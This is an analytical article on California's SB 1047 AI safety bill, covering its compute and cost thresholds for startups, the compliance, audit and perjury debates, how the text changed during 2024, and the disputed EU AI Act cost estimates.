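**A startup with $300 million that trains its own $120 million model** is the only one of the four that might be a developer, depending on the price of computing. This example assumes that the whole $120 million is spent on computing at market prices, with 35% utilisation.

| Price per chip-hour | Cost of 10^26 operations | Operations that $120 million buys | Covered model? | Cost of 3×10^25 operations |
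|---|---|---|---|---|
| $3.00 | $241 million | 5.0×10^25 | No | $72 million |
| $2.00 | $160 million | 7.5×10^25 | No | $48 million |
| $1.40 | $112 million | 1.07×10^26 | Yes | $34 million |
| $1.00 | $80 million | 1.5×10^26 | Yes | $24 million |
| $0.40 | $32 million | 3.7×10^26 | Yes | $9.6 million |

The startup passes the dollar test in every row, but it passes the operations test only if a chip-hour costs less than about $1.50. At 15% utilisation, the price would have to be below about 64 cents. Faster chips would have the same effect as lower prices. The duties began before training did, so the startup would need an answer while it could only forecast how long the run would last. A company this close to the threshold would have needed a lawyer and an engineer to work through the definition together.

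The startup's $300 million in funding would not affect whether SB 1047 covered it. If it trained three models for $90 million each, it would spend $270 million, but the bill would cover none of them because each fell below the $100 million threshold. If one of its models did exceed the threshold, the startup would have the same duties as Google. Under SB 53, the revenue threshold would exempt it from most duties.

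**A startup that rents out chips** would have needed a cluster capable of 10^20 operations a second to be covered. That takes about 101,000 H100-class chips at 9.89×10^14 operations a second each, or about 40,000 of Nvidia's newer GB300s, which are roughly two and a half times as fast at the same numerical precision. The bill didn't specify a precision, though, and chips perform more operations a second on shorter numbers, so a lawyer could have argued that a considerably smaller cluster qualified. The largest known data centre, according to Epoch AI's summary of its data, has the computing power of roughly 700,000 H100s and cost $35 billion. At the same cost per chip, 101,000 H100s would cost about $5 billion.

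A startup renting out 20,000 H100-class chips would therefore have had no duties under the bill's rules for computing clusters. The cluster definition left a gap, because a customer who rented all of those chips and ran them at 35% utilisation would reach 10^26 operations, the bill's compute threshold for covered models, in about five and a half months.

### What each side claimed about coverage

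On 1 July 2024, in *Response to inaccurate, inflammatory statements by Y Combinator & a16z*, Wiener (2024) told two of the bill's best-known opponents in the startup world that it covered "only large labs, not startups". Y Combinator runs a programme for new startups, and a16z is the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz. Wiener based his argument on the $100 million test already in the bill, treating any company that could spend that much on a model as a large lab. He did not list which companies were above or below that threshold.

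Andreessen Horowitz (2024) answered on 2 August that even early-stage AI startups have training costs that "routinely exceed this threshold". It cited the many AI startups, including several in its own portfolio, that had received well over $100 million from investors to pay for training. But the bill's $100 million threshold applied to the computing cost of training one model, and investors' money also pays for salaries, experiments, several generations of models and the cost of running them for customers. The letter named no early-stage startup that had spent $100 million on computing for a single model.

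The firm's second claim, that the bill applied to fine-tuning "regardless of training costs", was partly right about the text at the time. The June version, as the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2024) summarised it, made a fine-tuned model a covered model at 3×10^25 operations, whatever it cost. But a startup still had to reach that threshold, which the firm quoted in the same letter. The firm also said that anyone who modified a covered model "in any way" would be subject to the law, because derivatives had no threshold. But making a derivative did not by itself bring duties, because the June version already limited "developer" to somebody who did the initial training or fine-tuned with enough computing power.

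SB 1047 would not have covered the three existing models that Andreessen Horowitz cited to show how quickly coverage would spread: Google's Gemini 1.0 Ultra, Meta's Llama 3.1-405B and probably OpenAI's GPT-4. Their entire training had used roughly 3×10^25 operations each, below the bill's threshold of 10^26. Andreessen Horowitz wrote that at least three models exceeded 3×10^25 and that the number covered would probably at least triple within the year, but 3×10^25 was the threshold for additional training of a model that was already covered.

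On 6 August, the startup advocacy group Engine (2024), also writing about the earlier text, expected computing to get cheaper while models improved, so that fixed thresholds would soon look arbitrary. It said regulators might raise the thresholds to follow the most advanced models, or lower them because developers could do more with less computing. Engine was right that the operations threshold would become outdated. But cheaper computing could not make the bill cover a startup that trained its own model for less than $100 million, because only the legislature could change that amount. The fine-tuning rule was more vulnerable to falling computing prices because it had no dollar test yet. In the last row of the table, 3×10^25 operations cost less than $10 million.

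Wiener's amendments of 15 August dealt with this. A person who spent less than $10 million on computing to fine-tune a covered model would not be a developer, and no agency could change that figure, according to Calvin's *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview*, written for the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, one of the bill's sponsors. The amendments also made clear that a company would count as a developer only if it did the whole threshold amount of fine-tuning itself. Otherwise, fine-tuning that other people had done on an open model before releasing it might have counted towards a startup's total.

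At 2024 prices, the $10 million test probably made little difference. At the table's price of $2 per chip-hour, reaching 3×10^25 operations would have cost $48 million, so anyone who met the operations test would also have met the dollar test. The dollar test would have protected developers who spent less than $10 million if prices fell far enough or an agency lowered the operations threshold after 2027. Founders could also have checked the dollar figure against an invoice.

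After the amendments, Wiener defended the bill by saying it applied only to models that cost more than $100 million to train or $10 million to fine-tune. West Hawaii Today's *Gavin Newsom vetoes California’s contentious AI safety bill* (2024) reported that this would exempt "most smaller startups", which is more accurate than "not startups". The Assembly committee had also allowed for exceptions in June, writing that the bill would not create "exorbitant costs for startups seeking to train large models".

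Engine's better argument was that the bill could hurt startups it did not cover. Many of them save money by adapting open models that larger companies release. If the threat of liability made those companies release fewer models, startups would have less choice and might pay more. The $100 million and $10 million tests would not have prevented this, even though they exempted these startups from the bill. SB 1047 never took effect, so nobody can measure how many releases it would have prevented.

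### Who has trained above 10^26 operations since

In July 2024, according to Wiener, no publicly released model had used 10^26 operations. The first recorded in Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) was xAI's Grok-3, released in February 2025. Epoch AI's list from about mid-2025 puts Grok-3 at 4.6×10^26 and gives one other model a figure above the threshold, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, at 1.5×10^26. Epoch calls the Claude Opus 4 estimate speculative and thinks the true number could be as low as 5×10^25.

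Public estimates in mid-2025 put one developer above 10^26 operations with reasonable confidence, and a second with less. The real number was probably higher, because Epoch had no estimates for several leading models from OpenAI and Google. The number has surely risen since, because the computing power used to train frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year, according to Epoch. Epoch tracks the computing use of five leading developers: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI, the successor to xAI. All five have probably passed 10^26 by now, but most do not publish the figure.

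xAI is the best example for Andreessen Horowitz's side. It started in 2023 and crossed the threshold within two years, so a young, investor-funded company did end up where the bill would have covered it. It was hardly short of money for lawyers, though. At $2 a chip-hour and 35% utilisation, Grok-3's training would have cost about $740 million. Anthropic, founded in 2021, is the other likely case. If "startup" means a young company with investors, Wiener was wrong to say that the bill covered none. If it means a company that would struggle to pay for an audit, the public data give no example of one above 10^26 operations.

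Young companies appear more often at lower levels of computing power. Epoch AI's 2025 list has 33 models trained with at least 10^25 operations, the level at which the EU presumes systemic risk. They include models from the startups Mistral and Inflection, which were trained with between 1×10^25 and 2.1×10^25 operations. SB 1047 would not have covered those startups' models.

A startup's total spending can far exceed the cost of one model. Axios' *Open-source AI gets more compute from SpaceX* (2026) reported that Reflection, a startup that builds open models, would pay SpaceXAI $150 million a month for computing from July 2026 until 2029. One month's payment exceeds SB 1047's cost threshold for a model. Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) described the company's first open model in November. Beam uses 23.4 billion parameters at a time, and Reflection trained it on 23.8 trillion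 tokens, or pieces of text. By the usual rule of thumb of six operations per active parameter per token, this stage of training took about 3.3×10^24 operations, or 3% of the bill's computing threshold.

Reflection then ran reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and error, on 10,500 chips for four weeks. The earlier stage had used 6,144 chips for slightly less time. If the chips did as much useful work per hour in both stages, the total was about 9×10^24 operations, less than a tenth of 10^26. The two stages used roughly 11 million chip-hours, so they would have cost more than $100 million only if each chip rented for at least about $9 an hour. Beam would almost certainly have fallen below the bill's operations threshold, and probably below its dollar threshold too.

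Other well-funded startups may have even less to regulate. Safe Superintelligence, founded in June 2024, has raised about $8 billion and released no models or products, according to the forecasting company FutureSearch. SB 1047's duties began before training, so they would have applied if the company had trained something large in private. It could have done so, but its funding alone doesn't show whether it did.

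Forecasts of rapid growth count models, not companies. In 2025 Epoch AI projected about 30 notable models above 10^26 operations by the start of 2027 (roughly 10 to 80, depending on investment) and more than 200 by 2030. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) forecasts 45 to 148 by the end of 2028. A handful of developers could account for most of these, since each releases several models a year. The forecasts also apply only an operations threshold. If computing gets much cheaper, some of those models will cost less than $100 million, and SB 1047 would not have covered them. Andreessen Horowitz called it "a virtual certainty" that the thresholds would soon cover many startups. More than two years later, publicly available figures don't support that prediction.

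### Newsom's objection to size and cost

In his veto message of 29 September 2024, Newsom (2024) objected to the bill's thresholds. He thought the central question was whether to regulate a model by its cost and number of computations or by its actual risks. He warned that a law aimed only at the largest and most expensive models could give the public "a false sense of security", because smaller, specialised models might prove equally or more dangerous. He also complained that the bill applied strict standards to "even the most basic functions" of large systems, without considering whether a system worked in a high-risk setting, made critical decisions or used sensitive data.

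In his veto message, Newsom worried about holding back innovation but didn't mention startups or the price of compliance. His main criticism points towards covering more small companies. Regulating smaller models because some are dangerous would reach developers that SB 1047 left out, and regulating by use would be closer to Colorado's law, which covers companies of any size. *Senator Wiener Responds to Governor Newsom Vetoing Landmark AI Bill*, from Wiener's office, quotes his complaint that the governor faulted the bill both for not going far enough and for going too far. SB 53 kept the threshold of 10^26 operations despite the veto message.

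## The work for lawyers and auditors in SB 1047

Suppose Newsom had signed SB 1047 and it covered the hypothetical startup with $300 million in funding and a $120 million model. A careful lab would have done some of the required work, especially the testing, even without the bill. The argument over the bill's cost was mostly about the remaining work, which needed lawyers and auditors.

### Before training

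The startup would have had to write its safety protocol before training the model. The California Legislature's final text required the protocol to cover the company's protections and tests, the conditions for shutting down the model, and the procedure for changing the protocol. Its requirements had to be objective and detailed enough for an outsider to check whether the company had followed them.

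Engineers would have supplied most of the content. They would have chosen which dangerous abilities to test for and worked out how somebody might bring those abilities back by modifying a copy of the model. They would also have built a way to stop training and switch off every copy the company controlled, and secured the model against skilled, well-funded attackers.

The lawyer's main job would have been deciding how much the company should promise in its protocol. A court could have considered whether the company had followed that protocol, so precise commitments increased its legal risk. A promise to test before each release whether a model could help with biological weapons is easy to break, and a violation is easy to detect. A promise to test "as appropriate" is safer for the company, but it probably wouldn't have met the requirement for objective detail.

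The startup then had to publish the protocol and send a copy to the state attorney general. It could remove passages only to protect public safety, trade secrets or legally confidential information, so a lawyer would have needed a reason for each cut. If the startup made a material change, it had to publish the new version within 30 days. It also had to put senior staff in charge of compliance, and keep the uncut protocol and every revision until five years after it withdrew the model.

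### Before release and every year afterwards

Before releasing its model, the startup would have had to assess whether the model could cause or "materially enable" a critical harm. Critical harms included mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, and mass casualties or $500 million in damage from either a cyberattack on critical infrastructure or serious crimes that a model committed with little human oversight. To test whether the model could help someone make biological weapons, engineers might have written several hundred questions, paid biologists to grade the answers, and repeated the test on a copy without safeguards. The startup would have had to record the tests in enough detail for outsiders to repeat them.

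The bill prohibited releasing a model if the remaining risk was "unreasonable", so a company would have had to decide whether it was. An engineer could report that the model answered 40% of a test's questions correctly, but whether 40% was too high was partly a legal question, and a cautious company would have wanted a lawyer's written opinion on it.

The same steps would have applied to in-house use. The law firm Foley & Lardner (2024) noted in July that the bill restricted commercial and public use but didn't mention private use, which left companies with in-house models unsure whether the restrictions applied to them. The final text covered every use except training, reasonable evaluation and legal compliance, so the startup's programmers would have had to wait for the assessment before using the new model to help write code.

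The bill required the startup to send the attorney general a statement of compliance within 30 days of first using or releasing the model, and every year after that. The chief technology officer or someone more senior had to sign it. The statement had to assess what critical harms the model might cause and how likely the protocol was to fail. It also had to describe how the officer had checked the company's compliance, including the documents reviewed and the outsiders consulted. A careful officer would have asked each team to confirm its part in writing before signing.

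The bill exempted the protocol and the audit report from California's public records law, but not the statement of compliance. A lawyer would probably have drafted the statement assuming that a journalist or a competitor might read it.

The yearly review was mostly engineering work. The company had to compare its protocol with the model's current abilities and with what other developers were doing, then re-examine its safeguards. It would have needed a lawyer if the protocol changed, because it had to publish any material change.

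The startup would have needed a lawyer at short notice for incident reports, which were due within 72 hours of its learning of a safety incident or having good reason to believe one had happened. Incidents included theft of the model's weights, a serious failure of the company's controls, and the model acting without a user's request, but only if they demonstrably increased the risk of a critical harm. AI agents do unrequested things fairly often, so much of the work would have been deciding which events not to report and recording why.

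The bill also required an anonymous channel for employees and contractors to report violations. It required the company to send monthly updates to each person who used the channel, inform its directors every quarter and keep the records for seven years. A large company may already run a similar hotline. Anonymity is hard to provide in a startup with thirty employees, so the startup might have had to hire an outside firm to run the channel.

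### An audit before there were rules for audits

From January 2026, the startup would have needed an independent audit every year. The auditor would have had to assess the company's steps to comply, list any violations, recommend improvements and examine its internal controls, including whether the senior staff in charge had real authority. The lead auditor would have had to sign the report, and the company would have had to publish it with any permitted redactions.

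An auditor could easily have checked some of these duties, such as whether the company published a revised protocol within 30 days. But the audit would have covered all of the developer's main duties, several of which required reasonable care, and that is much harder to audit. Normally, a judge or jury hears experts on both sides and then decides whether the care taken was reasonable. The auditor would have had to give an opinion on a legal question that no court had yet considered for this kind of model, or check only whether the company had followed its own protocol.

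Andreessen Horowitz complained in its August letter that audits would be difficult for both auditors and companies without standard measures of AI safety. The final bill only partly dealt with this. It directed California's Government Operations Agency to write binding rules for audits, but gave it until 1 January 2027, a year after the audit requirement began. Until then, auditors would have had only "best practices for auditors" to follow, in a field with few established practices. A firm signing one of the first reports might well have charged extra for the risk, or hedged its conclusions until they were of little use.

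The penalties for auditors were unclear too. The clause penalizing auditors cited the paragraph about publishing the report, when it apparently should have cited the next one, which banned knowing misrepresentation. A more general clause would still have covered an auditor who lied, but the auditor's lawyer would have had to work that out.

The audit requirement changed over the summer. In June the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection made audits compulsory from 2028, when a developer would have needed a certificate from a state-accredited auditor before using or releasing a model. Under the final text, a startup could have released its model even with a critical audit report, which made each audit less risky for the company. But audits would have begun in 2026, two years earlier, and the state would no longer have accredited the auditors.

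### What the disputed phrases left open

The bill didn't say what probability of mass casualties counted as an "unreasonable risk". It listed four factors, none of them conclusive, for a court to consider in deciding whether a developer had taken reasonable care: the quality of its protocol, whether it had followed the protocol, how the protocol compared with those of developers of similarly powerful models, and how rigorously it had investigated the risks.

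The comparison with other developers could have helped or hurt a startup. Its competitors at this level would have been companies like OpenAI and Google, which have large safety teams, and a court might have expected the startup to come close to their standard. But those companies would have had to publish their protocols, so the startup's lawyer could have used one as a starting point. The startup would still have needed its own test results and security.

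"Reasonable care" was the least novel of the phrases. California's Civil Code already makes people responsible for injuries they cause through a lack of ordinary care, as the California Senate Judiciary Committee (2024) noted in its analysis of the bill. A developer whose model helped to kill someone could be sued for negligence with or without SB 1047. Brookings' *Misrepresentations of California's AI safety bill* (2024) therefore described the bill as mostly clarifying an existing duty rather than creating a burdensome new one.

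SB 1047's standard of care resembled negligence law, but the bill would have required more paperwork. Negligence law lets injured people claim damages after an accident. SB 1047 would also have made companies publish a safety protocol, hire an auditor and send the attorney general a yearly statement, even when nothing had gone wrong. Those requirements would have produced regular legal and audit fees.

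Andreessen Horowitz argued that existing liability was also narrower than Wiener claimed. Contracts govern most software use, and California courts often bar negligence claims for purely financial losses when a contract covers the matter. This argument has some merit for a cyberattack that costs businesses $500 million in lost sales, but little for mass casualties, because the victims have suffered more than a financial loss and most would never have signed a contract with the developer.

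In August, the bill's wording changed from "enable" to "materially enable". The bill didn't define "materially", but it excluded harm from information that an ordinary person could reasonably find elsewhere. It also excluded harm from a model combined with other software if the model didn't materially add to that software's ability to cause the harm. Chamber of Progress' *SB 1047 Pushes Tech Innovation out of CA* had raised concerns about a hacker who writes all his own malicious code but uses AI for the email. Under the final text, a cyberattack counted only if the model carried it out or gave "precise instructions" for it, so help with the email alone probably wouldn't have been enough. Other cases were harder to judge, such as a model that saves a skilled attacker three weeks of work.

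SB 1047 also covered harms "of comparable severity", a catch-all for grave threats to public safety that weren't on its list. A lawyer could have argued for a long time about whether this included a week-long blackout or the collapse of a payment system. The bill also set no number for "mass casualties". SB 53 later addressed both problems by setting numerical thresholds and limiting the ways a model could contribute to the harm.

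### How the text changed between March and August 2024

| | March | June | Final text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exemption for models judged safe | Yes, if the developer could rule out dangerous abilities before training | None | None |
| Standard | "Reasonably exclude the possibility" of a dangerous ability | "Reasonable assurance" against unreasonable risk | "Reasonable care" |
| Signed document | Safety determination under penalty of perjury | Yearly certification under penalty of perjury | Yearly statement, no perjury clause |
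| Outside audit | Only where appropriate | Certificate before use or release, from 2028 | Yearly report, from 2026 |
| Regulator | New Frontier Model Division | Same division, under a five-member board | Existing agency, with a nine-member board |
| Civil penalty | Up to 10% of development cost, then 30%, excluding labour | Same | Up to 10% of computing cost, then 30%, and only after harm or an imminent threat |

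Before the June amendments, the bill let a developer avoid most duties by certifying that its model would have no dangerous abilities, but the developer had to decide this before the model existed. The California Chamber of Commerce called this a catch-22. The Assembly committee abolished the exemption, so developers no longer needed lawyers to determine whether a model qualified, but every covered developer had to write a protocol and assess its model. The change also removed a protection for developers who had claimed the exemption in good faith and then reported their mistake.

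The change from "reasonable assurance" to "reasonable care" in August probably reduced uncertainty. The earlier text specified only that reasonable assurance did not mean full or practical certainty, and Andreessen Horowitz objected that this left everything short of certainty unexplained. Courts have centuries of decisions on reasonable care. Brookings expected "less rigor in safety and more certainty in the legal environment", which seems right. None of those decisions concerned a frontier model, though, so in the first few years a lawyer could have told the startup how judges reason about care but not how much testing they would demand.

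Removing the Frontier Model Division mostly replaced one kind of uncertainty with another. Developers no longer faced a regulator that might expand its powers and could charge them fees for filing their certifications, but they also lost the office that was supposed to accredit auditors, explain the duties and draft model jury instructions. The Government Operations Agency took over the guidance and the audit rules, with the same deadline of January 2027. Until then, a startup with questions would have had to ask its own lawyer.

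Some smaller changes clearly helped. Calvin explained that developers would have to record specific tests before release instead of specifying them before training, when they might not yet know which ones they would need. Engine had complained that certifying safety before training would be guesswork. The bill had already dropped the determination Engine criticized, but its June text still required developers to name their tests in advance, so the complaint had some basis.

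The limit on civil penalties mattered more. With a $120 million model, the startup could have faced a penalty of up to $12 million for a first violation and $36 million for a later one. After August, it faced these penalties only if the violation hurt somebody, damaged or led to the theft of property, or posed an imminent threat to public safety. These harms could be much smaller than a "critical harm", and the attorney general could still ask a court to order a company to comply before any harm occurred. Brookings therefore slightly overstated the limit when it wrote that the attorney general could sue only over a critical harm that had happened or was imminent. A late or badly written protocol would probably not have led to a fine, but it could have led to a lawsuit.

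On 19 August, members of Congress who had opposed the bill acknowledged that the amendments had made it clearer and more flexible, but they still saw "substantial problems" with its basic design (House Science Committee Democrats, 2024).

### Perjury and the fear of prison

The perjury clause got the most attention but probably had the least effect on legal bills. Y Combinator wrote in June that developers could go to jail "simply for failing to anticipate misuse". The Markup's *Why Silicon Valley Is Trying So Hard to Kill This AI Bill* (2024) reported that more than 130 startup founders had signed a letter against the bill with Y Combinator. Wiener called the jail claim categorically false, replying that perjury means knowingly making a false statement under oath and that "good faith mistakes are not perjury".

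Wiener described perjury law correctly. Brookings gave the same account of perjury in California and added that prosecutors rarely charge it and win even less often, because intent is hard to prove. Andreessen Horowitz conceded most of the point in its own letter by describing the test as willfulness together with knowledge of the facts.

The officer who signed the certification had to make judgements about harms that had never happened. DeepLearning.AI's *California's Proposed AI Safety Law Puts Developers at Risk* pointed out that even leading researchers weren't sure what harms models might cause, and questioned how a team of developers could declare them under penalty of perjury. An honest officer would almost certainly not have been convicted, but even a small risk of prison is a strong reason to pay a lawyer for a second opinion.

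The August amendments removed the perjury clause and renamed the certification a "statement of compliance", but its contents stayed nearly the same. The officer still had to assess the possible harms and the chance that the protocol would fail, and existing law on false documents still applied. A lawyer would have had almost as much to review as before.

### The argument about outside counsel

Andreessen Horowitz argued that startups would need lawyers for the certification because the officer signing it had to judge which risks to include. The lawyers would recommend including "a litany of risks", since leaving one out was dangerous and adding one had no downside. This would make the document longer and less informative. In its view, the requirement would strengthen large companies, which have "armies of lawyers" on staff, while startups would have to pay expensive outside counsel.

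The prediction about long lists of risks is believable, because economists expect this kind of over-compliance when a standard is unclear. The firm cited research on financial disclosures that found analysts made worse decisions once companies disclosed more than a certain amount. The yearly audit might have shortened the lists a little, but auditors look more for missing risks than for superfluous ones.

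The argument that legal fees give large companies market power is weaker, because it depends on the size of the fees. If the startup bought 1,000 hours of outside advice a year at $750 an hour, the illustrative rate used earlier, it would pay $750,000. A large company using its own lawyers at about $188 an hour would pay $188,000 for the same work. The difference of roughly $560,000 is substantial, but it is less than half a percent of the $120 million the startup spends on computing. The legal work would have to be many times larger to determine which companies could compete at this level.

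Andreessen Horowitz wrote in a footnote that even well-funded AI startups spend most of their money on computing and have little left for lawyers. It cited an article about how much money OpenAI might lose in 2024. OpenAI was spending heavily on computing, but it is a poor example of a company with little left for lawyers.

Midha (2024), a partner at the firm, had made a broader version of the argument in June. *What You Need to Know About SB 1047* called the bill a "regressive tax" on innovation and asked whether training costs included salaries, data or earlier training runs. The bill counted only computing at market prices, which excluded salaries and data. It didn't specify how to treat failed or preliminary runs, so a startup near the $100 million threshold might have paid for advice on whether to count them.

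The venture capital association NVCA (2024) made the more general argument, in a letter of 6 August, that additional compliance work has an "outsized impact" on startups because they are small teams focused on building a product. This fixed-cost argument is reasonable, but NVCA supported it by quoting a requirement to "reasonably exclude the possibility" of a hazardous capability, which legislators had already removed from the bill. The association either hadn't read the current text or hadn't updated its letter. The letter is therefore a poor guide to the bill's cost, though it suggests that the changing drafts were hard to follow even for a professional lobby.

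Wiener's main reply was that the large labs had already promised the White House that they would test their models for safety. If so, they would have done the testing without the bill, which would have added only the cost of extra documentation, legal review and auditing. A new company that had made no such promise would also have had to count the cost of testing, unless it would have tested anyway.

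The Assembly committee called the requirements "not onerous" and ruled out "exorbitant costs" for startups. It relied on the $100 million threshold and on the similarity between the bill's risk assessments and what developers already said they did. It gave no estimate of hours or fees, and costs could be high without being exorbitant. The committee was also assessing requirements it had helped shape, since the amendments it proposed in the same document made audits compulsory.

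### Who was arguing, and with what numbers

Nearly everyone in this debate had something to gain. Andreessen Horowitz managed funds with stakes in nearly 100 AI developers. Andreessen Horowitz and Y Combinator also owned stakes in OpenAI, according to Transformer's *Tech companies are trying to kill California's AI regulation bill*, so the investors speaking for small startups had money in one of the companies the bill was most likely to cover. NVCA represents investors, and Engine represents startups. Among supporters, Wiener wanted his bill to pass, and Calvin worked for one of its sponsors. Brookings had no obvious financial interest, but its article was about opponents' errors and didn't look for exaggeration among supporters.

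The large technology companies mostly opposed the bill too. Google wrote that it would make California "one of the world’s least favorable jurisdictions" for AI, and Meta said it would deter innovation. Supporters took this opposition as a sign that the bill didn't favour big companies. It is some evidence of that, but a big company can oppose a bill that raises its costs even if the bill would hurt its smaller rivals more.

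Letters like these are good evidence of which clauses worried people, and legislators changed several of those clauses within weeks. They can also reveal problems in the text, as the complaint about audit standards did. They can't show how much compliance would have cost, because the people writing them had strong reasons to assume the worst or the best and didn't have to show any calculations.

Andreessen Horowitz, NVCA and Engine put no dollar figure on SB 1047's compliance burden, and neither did Wiener, Brookings or the Assembly committee. The large sums in NVCA's letter measured investment, including the $31 billion raised by more than 850 Californian AI startups in 2024. That is about $36 million per startup, far less than the cost of training one covered model.

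Zvi Mowshowitz, a blogger who supported the bill, wrote in *Guide to SB 1047* that the audit was the first requirement that might impose real costs a company wouldn't otherwise have. Traders in a prediction market he had set up gave an 81% chance that an audit would be available for less than $500,000 if the bill became law. He described the market as very lightly traded, so the figure reflects the guesses of a few people.

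Mowshowitz also thought it highly unlikely that audits would cost more than 1% of what a developer spends on computing to train a model, because developers replace most models within a few years. At $500,000 each, three yearly audits would cost $1.5 million, or 1.25% of the startup's $120 million. His estimate holds only if audits cost somewhat less than $500,000, the startup withdraws the model within about two years, or one audit covers several models. It also excludes lawyers' fees and the time engineers would have spent answering the auditor's questions.

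## The European Union's cost estimates and the dispute over them

The European Commission paid for a cost estimate before it proposed the AI Act, unlike the two sides in the SB 1047 debate. The Brussels think tank CEPS and two consultancies, ICF and Wavestone, finished the work in April 2021, the month the Commission published its draft. People still quote two figures from that year, an extra 17% on the cost of an AI system and €400,000 for a small firm. Both apply only under particular conditions, and neither measures what a company spent to comply.

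### Where the 17% comes from

The estimate covers five duties that the Commission listed in a policy paper in 2020. *Study to Support an Impact Assessment of Regulatory Requirements for Artificial Intelligence* (Renda, Arroyo and colleagues, 2021) divides each duty into small tasks, such as checking data, holding an internal meeting or correcting errors. It bases the time for each task on standard tables that the German government uses to estimate the cost of regulation. It then multiplies the time by €32 an hour, the EU average for the information and communication sector, and adds the cost of extra staff and purchases.

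| Duty | Hours | Cost at €32 an hour | Extra staff and purchases | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training data | 86 | €2,763 | – | €2,763 |
| Documents and records | 37 | €1,190 | €3,200 | €4,390 |
| Information for users | 113 | €3,627 | – | €3,627 |
| Human oversight | 27 | €864 | €6,900 | €7,764 |
| Robustness and accuracy | 79 | €2,533 | €8,200 | €10,733 |
| All five | 343 | €10,977 | €18,300 | €29,277 |

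The extra staffing amounts to a fifth of a full-time employee and costs €12,800 a year. Security testing and additional data make up the other €5,500.

Renda and colleagues calculated that the €29,277 total was 17.2% of the cost of developing a hypothetical €170,000 product. They based the €170,000 roughly on online price guides, which put a custom AI system at about €5,000 to €250,000. They thought the exact amount mattered little because they assumed that compliance costs rise in proportion to development costs. This assumption rules out fixed costs, which would weigh more on startups. A hiring tool that cost €50,000 to develop would need €8,600 of compliance work at 17.2%, but €29,277, or 59%, if the work took as long as it does for the €170,000 product.

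It is also unclear how often a company would pay. Renda and colleagues call the €29,277 an annual cost, but their economy-wide forecasts count it only once for every €170,000 spent on AI. If a company paid it every year, five years of compliance would cost 86% as much as developing the product.

Experts at the team's workshops said that €32 an hour was too low for AI specialists. The team kept this figure, the EU average, and replied that the experts worked in Europe's richer economies. At twice the wage, the five duties would cost about €53,000, or 31% of the development cost. The team also allowed only €5,000 for security testing, although it had found that penetration tests alone, in which specialists try to break into a system, were priced at €5,000 to €10,000.

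The estimate leaves out fees for outside lawyers and consultants, a major worry for startups. Renda and colleagues explained that these fees depend too much on the company and on a legal text that wasn't final. They did collect hourly rates for legal experts, of €250 to €1,600. At those rates, 50 hours of advice would cost between €12,500 and €80,000, so legal fees alone could exceed the €29,277. Everyone the team consulted agreed that such fees would fall disproportionately on smaller firms.

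The 17% figure errs in the other direction because it makes no allowance for work that companies already do. To subtract that work, the team ranked 17 industries by how intensively they use data. It assumed that IT companies, at the top, would avoid half the cost, while transport companies would at first avoid about 6%. It also assumed that other industries would catch up as they learned the rules, which brought the average reduction to 36% by 2025 and the cost per product down to €18,629, or 11%. For an IT startup, the cost would be about €14,600. Subtracting existing work is right in principle, but the 36% is not much better than a guess because it depends on the assumed 50% reduction for IT companies.

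### The price of a quality management system

A quality management system costs far more than the five duties. The team based its estimate of that cost on figures from Koen Cobbaert, a health software specialist at Philips, for a company with 100 employees launching one medical device. Six of the 11 respondents to a workshop survey found his figures the most realistic.

| Item | Company without a system | Company upgrading an existing one |
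|---|---|---|
| Setting up or upgrading the system | €80,100–160,100 | €5,380 |
| Staff training | €1,600 | €1,070 |
| Outside audit of the system | €32,550–65,100 | €32,550–65,100 |
| Information security system | €30,000 | €30,000 |
| Outside audit of the security system | €32,550 | €32,550 |
| Documents about the system | €3,200 | €3,200 |
| Documents about the product | €10,000–30,000 | €10,000–30,000 |
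| Outside review of the product documents | €3,000–7,500 | €3,000–7,500 |
| One-off total | €193,000–330,050 | €117,750–174,800 |
| Upkeep per year | €71,400 | €71,400 |

(The original table has its two column headings the wrong way round, but the text beside it gives the totals correctly.)

Yearly upkeep consists of €9,000 for an outside audit and €62,400 for a full-time employee to look after the system. Renda and colleagues write that a company with an existing system would pay for this oversight anyway, so its cost is part of business as usual, but their table still includes the €62,400 for both companies. Without it, the company upgrading its system would pay only €9,000 a year.

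Medical devices are also more expensive to assess than many AI startups' products. The provider of a hiring tool may do its own conformity assessment, so it could skip the two outside audits and the outside review. In Cobbaert's example, that would cut the one-off cost by between €68,100 and €105,150 and remove the yearly €9,000.

### From 17% to €31 billion

In July 2021 the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank that opposed the draft, published headline estimates based on the team's figures. In *How Much Will the Artificial Intelligence Act Cost Europe?*, Mueller (2021) wrote that the Act would cost the European economy €31 billion over five years and reduce AI investment by almost 20%.

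CEPS replied in September. CEPS's *Clarifying the costs for the EU’s AI Act* (2021) called the figure grossly exaggerated and guessed that Mueller had multiplied 17% by the highest forecast of all AI spending from 2021 to 2025. The arithmetic fits. Adding up the team's yearly figures under different assumptions shows how much each one matters:

| Assumption, with the high forecast of AI spending | Cost to the EU, 2021–2025 |
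|---|---|
| Every AI system must comply, and none of the work is business as usual | €31.3 billion |
| 35% of systems must comply | €11.0 billion |
| 10% of systems must comply | €3.1 billion |
| 10%, less business-as-usual work | €2.4 billion |
| 10%, less business-as-usual work, plus certification | €4.4 billion |

CEPS objected that the main duties apply only to high-risk systems and that companies already do some of the work. The first objection lowers the estimate much more. Counting only the 10% of systems assumed to be high-risk cuts the total by 90%, while subtracting the work companies already do cuts the remainder by less than a quarter. The Commission expected the high-risk share to be between 5% and 15%, and Renda and colleagues acknowledged that the true share was unknown. It is still hard to know, partly because many companies aren't sure which risk class their products belong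 to.

Mueller assumed a larger share, about 35% of the economy by value, because he counted education, finance, health, IT and several other sectors as high-risk. CEPS correctly replied that the draft covered only specific uses within those sectors. In education, for example, it covered software that assesses students or decides who is admitted, but not software that draws up timetables. Even if 35% of all AI spending had been high-risk, the total would have been €11 billion, about a third of Mueller's figure.

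The forecast fall in investment is doubtful for the same reason. A company with a fixed budget and a 17% overhead would have about 15% less to spend on development, but only for its high-risk products.

According to ITIF's *The Fight to Define When AI Is ‘High Risk’*, Mueller defended his work by saying, correctly, that the debate came down to what fraction of systems would count as high-risk. He also said that his figure included the cost of a quality management system. Commission staff replied that their own assessment had left this cost out because most companies making AI systems already had a quality management system, so including it would be "misleading".

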